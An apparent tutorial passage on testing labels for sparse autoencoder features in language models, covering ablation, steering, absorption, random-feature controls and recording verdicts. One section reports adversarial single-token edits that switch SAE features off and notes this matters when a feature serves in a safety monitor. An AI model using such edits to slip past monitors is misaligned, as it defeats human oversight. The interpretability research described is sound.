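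The stability requirement may sometimes be too strict. For irregular past participles, such as "forgotten", ablating the candidates changed the grammatical sentences by only 0.016, compared with 0.029 for random features. The candidates failed because this difference was statistically significant, even though the change was smaller than the control's. Hardy and Padó list other explanations for the negative result. The right features may have low sensitivity scores, the SAE may have merged them into other features, or the model may spread the information over several layers.

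### Subtracting the baseline

The selectivity measure has a flaw. Write $L$ for a sentence's log-probability in the unedited run and $L'$ for its log-probability after ablation. The paper's measure is

$$L'_{\text{bad}} - L'_{\text{good}}$$

and it has to be positive. But this is the model's preference after ablation, not the change in its preference. A model that strongly prefers the grammatical sentence will usually still prefer it after ablation, so the measure stays negative even if the ablation helped the ungrammatical sentence more.

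The right measure is a difference in differences. It takes the change in each sentence, then subtracts one change from the other:

$$(L'_{\text{bad}} - L_{\text{bad}}) - (L'_{\text{good}} - L_{\text{good}})$$

This matters for ellipsis in GPT-2, where ablation made the ungrammatical sentences more probable by 0.379 and the grammatical ones by 0.294. The difference in differences is +0.085, but the paper's measure is −3.36, which counts as a failure, because the model preferred the grammatical sentences by about 3.4 before ablation. The measures disagreed in the opposite direction for island effects, which are limits on moving words out of certain clauses. Ablation made the ungrammatical sentences less probable by 0.796 and the grammatical ones by 0.735, so the difference in differences is −0.062, but the paper's measure is +0.004, which counts as a pass.

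The published GPT-2 figures for 12 of the 13 phenomena agree with the formula, so it isn't just a misprint. The figures for binding, which concerns words like "himself", are inconsistent with each other. Subtracting the baseline would change the sign for six phenomena. Five, including binding, would become positive, and island effects would become negative.

The comparison with random features doesn't have this flaw. The unedited preference is the same in both cases, so it cancels when we subtract the control from the candidates. For ellipsis, both measures then give +0.076.

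The correction wouldn't make the detailed GPT-2 results support the hypothesis, because none of the 13 phenomena met the stability requirement. It might matter more for Gemma-3, where most phenomena showed an effect on errors but only one per model met the selectivity requirement.

### Features that agreed with their labels

Tests of other grammatical features have had better results. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied number, gender, tense and similar properties in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, using text in 23 languages. They trained simple classifiers to recognise each property from a middle layer's activations, then found the 32 features that most influenced each classifier. One feature was on the list for all 15 languages that have grammatical gender.

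In Llama, ablating all the features that mattered in at least two languages reduced the classifiers' performance to 61% on average. Ablating just the most widely shared quarter of them reduced it to 64%. A few shared features therefore carry most of the information the classifiers use. The experiment measured the effect of ablation on the classifiers but not on the model's output, so it doesn't show that the model itself uses those features.

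Brinkmann and colleagues steered the models during translation between English, French, German and Turkish. For each grammatical property, such as tense or number, they picked one feature, set it to a multiple of its highest observed activation, and kept the reconstruction error. Steering a single feature was often enough to change the property, for example from present to past tense, but for some properties it wasn't. The steering rarely changed any other grammatical property.

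This check has the same purpose as Hardy and Padó's stability requirement, but it is easier to pass. A classifier's output for a translation can stay the same while many probabilities shift, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. The studies also test different labels. A model has to choose between singular and plural whenever it writes a verb, but it may not need a feature for "this sentence breaks a rule". It could give an ungrammatical word a low probability simply because it gave a different word a high one.

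Brinkmann and colleagues had to tune the steering strength for each property and language, and extreme values produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Some features that strongly affected a classifier had much less effect on what the model wrote.

An older example from *Scaling Monosemanticity* shows both kinds of test on one feature. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the feature was active on a Python function that misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". Templeton and colleagues then tried inputs that separated several possible labels:

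| Input | Result | Label it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The same misspelling in C and Scheme | active | errors in Python |
| "turn rihgt" in English directions | inactive | misspellings in any text |
| Division by zero in Python | active | misspellings in code |

The remaining label was "errors in code". The researchers pointed out that these results showed only what activated the feature, so they used steering to find out what it did. When they set the feature to three times its maximum on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they set it to −5 times its maximum on the faulty code, the model predicted the output a working program would have given. With an extra input marker at the end of the prompt, the model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected.

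The rewritten function is the most convincing of these results, because suppressing the words of an error message wouldn't be enough to produce it. However, Templeton and colleagues say this behaviour was sensitive to the exact prompt. Setting the feature to −5 times its maximum also adds something that the feature never contributes on real text, because this SAE's activations are never negative. Ablating the feature by setting it to zero would have been a better test of whether the model needs it to predict an error.

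Templeton and colleagues found that the features they examined in detail fitted their labels less well when weakly active. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter pointed out that if "code error" describes only a feature's strongest activations, ablating the feature by setting it to zero everywhere also removes whatever the weaker activations contribute to other tasks.

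### Strong activation doesn't mean a large effect

People often choose features for steering because they are active on the right text. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example of how this can go wrong in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". An activation-based method selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, but ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter as large. Guo, Li and Chen chose this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

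They also prove that activations on ordinary text can't settle the question in general. Such text shows how the output varies only for the combinations of activations that occur in it. If a steering edit moves $h$ in a direction along which $h$ never varies on that text, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

The model's weights supply the missing information. The gradient $\nabla_h R$ gives the change in $R$ for a small change in each entry of $h$, so the effect of ablating feature $i$ is approximately

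$$\Delta R \approx -z_i\, d_i \cdot \nabla_h R$$

summed over the edited tokens. One backward pass through the model gives this estimate for every feature at once. Across four combinations of model and SAE, Guo and colleagues found that it predicted the direction of the real effect in 91–97% of ablations that had any effect. A linear prediction based on activations was right in only 17–35%. That is worse than guessing, probably because this predictor used only the last token and so predicted no change for any feature that was inactive there.

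Feature sets chosen using the gradient also had larger ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or similar methods. For the film sentences, a tester could use the gradient to find the features with the largest predicted effect on $R$ for "not good", then ablate only those. The gradient estimate assumes a small edit, so it can't replace the ablation.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) explain why a feature's effect can differ from what its activation suggests. One set of SAE weights determines when a feature is active, and another determines what it adds to $h$. The two sets need not involve the same words. In Llama-3.1-8B, many early features had activation weights that lined up with a few related input words, while the directions they added to $h$ did not line up with any output words. The pattern was reversed in late layers.

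They also predicted from the weights alone which token each feature would promote most, then ablated 100 features per layer on text that strongly activated them. In 88–100% of cases, ablating the feature changed the predicted token's score more than ablating a matched control feature did. But they warn that ablation is the wrong test for a claim about which words activate a feature.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed a test for output labels that doesn't depend on a particular task. They have the model continue open-ended prompts such as "I think" while they strengthen either the labeled feature or one of two random ones. Another language model then reads the label and picks which of the three resulting sets of texts fits it, so guessing would be right a third of the time. On one group of Gemma-2 features, it picked correctly 49% of the time with labels written from activating text and 56%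 with labels written from the words that the feature's direction promotes. Labels that combined several kinds of evidence did better than either. A tester who has only an input label should therefore write a separate output label before steering.

### When a used feature seems unnecessary

Ablation can miss a feature that the model uses. Suppose two features both carry negation, and later layers respond to whichever is stronger. Ablating either one alone leaves $R$ for "not good" at −1.6, so a tester who ablates only one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Ablating both raises $R$ to 0.9.

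How much ablating a feature changes the model's output seems to depend on the SAE. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* examines features that respond to one word and its variants, so their input labels are in little doubt. Ablating them lowered the model's score for that word, relative to controls, in 178 of 208 layers tested. But the word's rank among the possible next tokens stayed close to its original value in 96–98% of cases with one family of SAEs, for two 8-billion-parameter models, and in only 62–71% with another family, for the Gemma-2 models.

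A null result is therefore weak evidence against an output label. The tester can check the score as well as the final answer, since the score may change when the answer doesn't. The tester can also repeat the ablation with a different SAE, or ablate a group of features active on the same sentences and compare the effect with that of ablating a random group of the same size. If only ablating the whole group has an effect, the output label applies to the group, and the test hasn't shown what any one feature contributes.

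### When an edit uses a route the model doesn't

The opposite error is also possible. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues that uses patching. Like Huang and colleagues' interchange test, patching copies activations from one input to another.

A version with two numbers shows how it works. The first number is 1 for negated sentences and 0 for others, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 on real text, but the output would change if it weren't. Now take the direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the two. To patch from a negated sentence with $s = (1,0)$ into an ordinary one with $h = (0,0)$ along this direction, the program computes

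$$h' = h + \big((s-h)\cdot v\big)\,v = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The second number is now ½, so the output changes. The direction tracks negation and the patch changes the answer, but the model never uses this route on real text. Ablation has the same problem, because removing the same direction from $(1,0)$ leaves $(\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{1}{2})$, which also changes the second number.

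As a precaution, the tester can compare the effects of the edit with those of the wording change it is supposed to imitate. If ablating a negation feature in "The film was not good" works through the model's usual route, activations in later layers should become more like those for "The film was good". If the edit activates features that are inactive on both sentences, there is reason to suspect that it works through a route the model does not normally use. Replacing the feature's activation with a value it takes on similar sentences also makes an unnatural combination of activations less likely, though in the two-number example even a natural value would have failed.

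### Strong steering and promoted words

Steering often needs a large edit to have a visible effect, and a large edit can break the model. This may have happened when Ma and colleagues steered reasoning features, since steering one of them pushed accuracy below chance. On the film sentences, such damage would move $R$ towards zero, lowering it for "good" and raising it for "bad", the same changes we would expect if the negation label were correct.

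The tester can start with an amount that the feature reaches on real text, such as its average activation on "not good", and increase it in steps. An effect that appears at natural strengths is more convincing than one that appears only at ten times the feature's maximum activation. Random features used for comparison need to disrupt the model as much as the tested feature does, but adding the same amount of each doesn't guarantee that. Gur-Arieh and colleagues adjusted the strength of each feature until the model's next-token probabilities had shifted by a fixed amount, measured with the same formula that Scott and colleagues used to compare two contexts.

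Steering may also just promote a word. A feature that makes the model more likely to write "not" would lower $R$ on every film sentence, because "I do not" contains that word. On the "good" sentence, this would look like negation. The "bad" sentence again separates the two explanations, because $R$ should rise if the feature represents negation and fall if it only promotes "not". Another safeguard is to use a measure that avoids the word, such as comparing "I loved it" with "I hated it".

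The court feature needs the same precaution. If steering makes the model write "court" more often, the feature might promote either the word itself or legal topics in general. A better prompt is "After the match, the court was empty. The last person to leave was the". Steering a feature that promotes legal topics should make "judge" more likely relative to "umpire", while steering one that only promotes the word "court" should leave their relative probability about the same.

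## Interpreting mixed results and revising the label

Real features often don't exactly match any column of a prediction table. In the six invented court pairs scored earlier, the activation at "court" fell clearly in four templates, fell by just under the threshold in another, and barely changed in template 5. Neither "legal topics" nor "the word *court*" predicts this combination of results.

When results are mixed, the tester should suspect the pair first, then the threshold, then the label, and only then the feature. The pair comes first because a new label can be made to fit all six results even if one of them comes from a faulty pair. The sentences and activations below are again invented, except those from a named experiment.

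### Checking the pair, the threshold and the label

| Suspect | What may have gone wrong | Extra pair | Suspicion confirmed if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cue | Template 5 reads "The match ended with an appeal, and the court was empty", and "appeal" is a legal word | The same trial and match sentences with "ended late" | the drop now appears |
| Read position | The event comes after "court", so both activations are the same nonzero number | The same sentences with the event first | the activations now differ |
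| Unnatural sentence | "After the lob, the court was empty" reads oddly | "After the match" and "After the lob", which are both about tennis | the activations differ |
| Threshold | A drop of 2.9 just misses a threshold of 3 | "After the murder trial" and "After the tennis match" | the drop is well above 3 |
| Label | The feature responds to "*court* as the venue of a contest" | "After the match, the court was empty" and "After the banquet, the court was empty" | only the match sentence activates the feature |
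| Feature as a unit | A second feature is active where this one is silent | The original pair, with both features measured | the two together match the label |

The tester should run the first three checks on every pair, including those that support the favoured label. A tester who looks for flaws only in surprising results will remove the word "appeal" from template 5 but keep an equally bad flaw that happened to support the label. The tester should also record each discarded pair and the reason for discarding it.

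A near miss is no reason to move the threshold for pairs already scored.

A revised label must predict a different result from the old one on at least one untested pair. "*Court* as the venue of a contest" meets this requirement because it predicts activity after "match" but not after "banquet", where the court is a royal one, while the old label, "the word *court*", predicts activity after both. "Legal topics, except in template 5" does not, because it adds no prediction about any new sentence.

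### A feature that responds to unrelated things

Suppose a feature is active on the last word of "After the trial, they thanked the judge" and of "After the match, they thanked the umpire". It may respond to two unrelated topics, law and tennis, or it may have a single broader meaning, such as "people who make official rulings".

Two more sentences can distinguish between these explanations: "After the exam, they thanked the examiner" and "After the match, they bought a racket". A feature for law and tennis should be active on "racket" but not on "examiner", and a feature for people who make rulings should do the opposite. If neither word activates the feature, it may respond only to a few particular words.

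If the feature does have two meanings, each needs its own pairs and its own score. A combined match share of 65% could come from a label that is right on 9 of 10 legal pairs but only 4 of 10 tennis pairs. In that case, the legal part of the label is sound and the tennis part needs more work.

### A concept split across several features

One concept can also be spread over several features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this in *A is for Absorption* (2024) with the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they found two features for words that begin with L, one for capital L and one for lowercase l. Using both features instead of one raised the F1 score for detecting these words by about 0.08, while each further feature added less than 0.01.

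The court feature could be split in the same way. Suppose one feature is active only on "After the murder trial, the court was empty" and another only on "After the patent hearing, the court was empty". The labels would then be "criminal law" and "civil law". "Legal topics" is too broad for either feature, but it may fit the two together.

This kind of split is easy to work with because the tester can predict which feature an input will activate, then check. For example, an input about a burglary should activate the first feature, and one about a divorce should activate the second.

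### Absorption

A general feature sometimes has unexpected exceptions. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that was active on most words beginning with S and detected them with an F1 of 0.81. It was inactive on "short", although the model can spell that word. A more specialised feature for "short" and its variants was active instead, a pattern they call absorption.

The specialised feature also carried the information about the letter. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a simple classifier's direction for detecting an initial S, about a fifth of the general feature's similarity. But it was about five times as active as the general feature, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect of any feature on the model's preference for the correct letter. Once the part of it along the classifier's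 direction was removed, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

Absorption follows from the way SAEs are trained. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $q$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Every "short" token contains both, so $h = p + q$. Suppose the two features compute

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((p-\delta q)\cdot h\big) = 1-\delta, \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(q\cdot h) = 1$$

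and the SAE adds $p$ for the first and $q + \delta p$ for the second. The reconstruction is exact for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

$$(1-\delta)\,p + (q+\delta p) = p + q$$

The total activation is $2-\delta$. Training penalises activity, so it favours $\delta = 1$, where the general feature does not activate on "short". The general feature still has an activation of 1 on other S words, where $h = p$.

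Absorption can also be partial, so weak activation on one word can have the same cause as no activation. In a small simulation where the general property varied in strength, the general feature's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.22 when the specific property was also present. It fell to zero when the general property was a little weaker.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general feature doesn't activate at all and a single other feature clearly dominates. They measured absorption only for first letters. In Gemma-2-2B, they covered only layers 0 to 17, because after that the model moves the letter information to a later token. The derivation applies to any property nested inside another, so legal topics should be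 vulnerable too, but the letter results don't show how often absorption happens there.

### Testing a group of features

Absorption matters for the "tribunal" edit, where the label "legal topics" implies the feature should be active. Suppose feature A is inactive on "tribunal" but feature B is strongly active. To compare them, the tester can train a simple classifier on the model's activations to separate legal text from other text. If $w$ is the classifier's unit-length direction, feature $i$ contributes $z_i\, d_i \cdot w$ along it, where $z_i$ is the feature's activation and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. Suppose $d_i \cdot w$ is 0.6 for A and 0.12 for B.

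| Last word | A's activation | B's activation | Combined contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the trial, they thanked the judge. | 6.0 | 0 | 3.6 |
| After the trial, they thanked the lawyer. | 5.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| After the trial, they thanked the tribunal. | 0 | 30.0 | 3.6 |
| After the match, they thanked the umpire. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature A alone matches the label "legal topics" on three of the four sentences, and features A and B together match it on all four. The label therefore fits the pair, but it needs an exception for "tribunal" when applied to A alone. "The word *court*" isn't a better label for A just because A is inactive on "tribunal", since A is active on "judge" and "lawyer".

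The classifier also makes it harder to use absorption as an excuse. If it doesn't classify "tribunal" as legal, the model may not represent the property there at all, in which case B has nothing to absorb. Chanin and colleagues counted only words that their classifier got right. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that an inactive feature doesn't show that the information is absent.

Adding features freely could make almost any label fit, since a group with one feature for each legal word would match "legal topics" perfectly. The tester should choose the group using one set of words, test it on others, and compare it with random groups of the same size. B should also pass an ablation test on "tribunal", although a null result may only mean that the model has a redundant pathway.

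### Exceptions found by an adversarial search

Some exceptions turn up only when someone searches for them. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, used a program to search for the single changed or added token in a sentence that would most affect the SAE's features. In Gemma-2-9B, on a set of harmful instructions, they could switch over 60% of the selected features on or off, and about 90% when the aim was to switch a feature off. The search consistently failed to switch on the features that were least active to begin with, many of which may never be active on any text.

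The models' activations still seemed to reflect what each text was about. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of three models to recognise harmful requests, business news, positive sentiment and texts about the arts. After the edits, the share of cases the classifiers missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points.

That check covers only broad properties, so it doesn't show that every feature that became inactive should have stayed active. If an edit removes the only mention of explosives from a harmful request, a feature for explosives should become inactive even though the request is still harmful. Another limitation is that Li and colleagues added "The previous sentence is about" and read the features at the end of the prompt, where a feature may be inactive even if it was active on the relevant word.

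Ordinary rewording had a much smaller effect on the selected features. When a language model replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap between the most active features before and after fell to 66–73%, but none of the selected features switched on or off. The features chosen for switching off were the most active on the original sentence, so most of the changes were presumably among weaker features.

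Whether an adversarial input refutes a label depends on which inputs the label is supposed to cover. One counterexample refutes a label meant to cover every possible string, but a label meant only for ordinary English isn't refuted by a failure that depends on a token no writer would use in that context. The tester should still record the failure as a limit on where the label holds. That limit is serious if the feature is part of a safety monitor, because people who want to evade the monitor can choose their inputs.

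The tester can also check whether the odd token suggests a better label. Suppose replacing "After" with the Spanish word "Según" in "After the trial, the court was empty" makes the feature inactive. The tester should then put "Según" into other legal sentences and try other Spanish words. If these changes all have the same effect, the tester should narrow the label to "legal topics in purely English text". If only the original sentence is affected, the result is an isolated exception.

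### When cue and concept are mixed

Strict tests can also reject a feature for responding to wording as well as meaning. Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to stay stable when a paraphrase changes vocabulary, tone or style but keeps the logic. They call their definition "intentionally strict" and acknowledge that cue words and reasoning often occur together. One objection is that a feature that responds to both cue words and reasoning would fail even though it carries some information about reasoning.

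A crossed set shows what such a feature might look like:

| | With "therefore" | Without "therefore" |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| No reasoning | 4.0 | 0.2 |

Removing "therefore" from a reasoning text lowers the activation from 8.0 to 3.0, so the label "reasoning" fails the strict test. The label "the word *therefore*" also fails, because reasoning raises the activation by 4.0 when the word is present and by 2.8 when it is absent. Someone who applied the test only to "reasoning" might wrongly conclude that the feature just detects the word. "Reasoning, especially with explicit cue words" describes the feature better, and it doesn't predict that the activation will stay the same when a paraphrase removes the cue word.

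The objection is therefore correct that a feature can fail a strict test and still be relevant to reasoning. But this doesn't justify the stronger label, and that matters if somebody wants to use the feature to detect reasoning regardless of how it is worded.

The objection is also weaker against the published rejections than against the definition. The feature above keeps 38% of its activation without the cue, far above the 5% limit used in the search for counterexamples. This paraphrase therefore wouldn't have counted as a counterexample, although the language model could still have rejected the feature on other evidence.

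### Comparing with random features

A label can pass all its tests even if the SAE hasn't found anything that the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary SAEs alongside versions with some parts kept at or near random values. Labels for the best of these restricted versions had an average detection score of 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. The restricted versions also scored similarly on tests of how well single features identify concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and of editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

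The 0.87 comes from features that were only partly random. Each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. This leaves considerable freedom, because the direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the starting one. The encoder, which determines when each feature is active, was trained without restriction. When the encoder's weights were random instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

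Even so, 30% is a lot for features whose activation patterns come from random weights. The rate is probably this high because the model's activations are already organised by topic and wording, so a feature that is active only on the texts furthest along some random direction may pick out texts with something in common. With 73,728 features in the dictionary, some will match a nameable property by chance. "Legal topics" could then accurately describe when a feature is active without describing a step in the model's computation.

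Another experiment used artificial data built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, while still explaining about 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general.

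Their negative examples were random texts, so minimal pairs might separate ordinary features from random ones more clearly. To check, a tester could label features from an SAE with a random encoder, then test both these and the ordinary SAE's features on equally difficult pairs. If the random encoder's labels pass almost as often, passing is weak evidence of what the ordinary SAE learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that randomising the language model itself is a different check, since some structure is present before the model has learned anything.

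### Recording the verdict

| Verdict | When it applies | Example | What to add to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | The label predicts the sound pairs well, and every listed rival does clearly worse | "Legal topics" beats "the word *court*" | Plausible rivals that remain untested |
| Narrowed | The exceptions form a class that also holds in new templates | "Legal topics" becomes "criminal law" | The old wording and the pairs that ruled it out |
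| Split into several | The feature has separate meanings, and a broader label for all of them fails | "Law" and "tennis" | A separate result for each meaning |
| Rejected | A rival does clearly better, or the label does no better than it would on random features | "Formal news prose" fails on informal legal sentences | The winning rival, or the fact that none won |
| Undecided | Rivals remain tied, or the necessary pair is impossible to write | "Legal vocabulary" and "formal vocabulary", tested only on "plaintiff" | The pair or measurement that would decide |

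The record of each verdict should list the rival labels tested, the pairs (including discarded ones), the model, the layer, and the language, kind of text and sentence lengths covered. It should also say whether anyone searched for adversarial tokens. It should identify the exact SAE, because SAEs can scale their directions differently, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note, and a threshold of 3 in one may mean something else in another. If the verdict applies to a group of features, the record should list them and say how the tester chose them.

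For feature A, the record might read: "We narrowed the label *legal topics* to exclude the word *tribunal*, where feature B is active. We tested it against *the word court*, *formal news prose* and *court in legal text* on 18 pairs from six templates. We discarded two further pairs because both versions contained *appeal*. The tests covered layer 12 and used natural English sentences of up to 15 words. We did no adversarial search."
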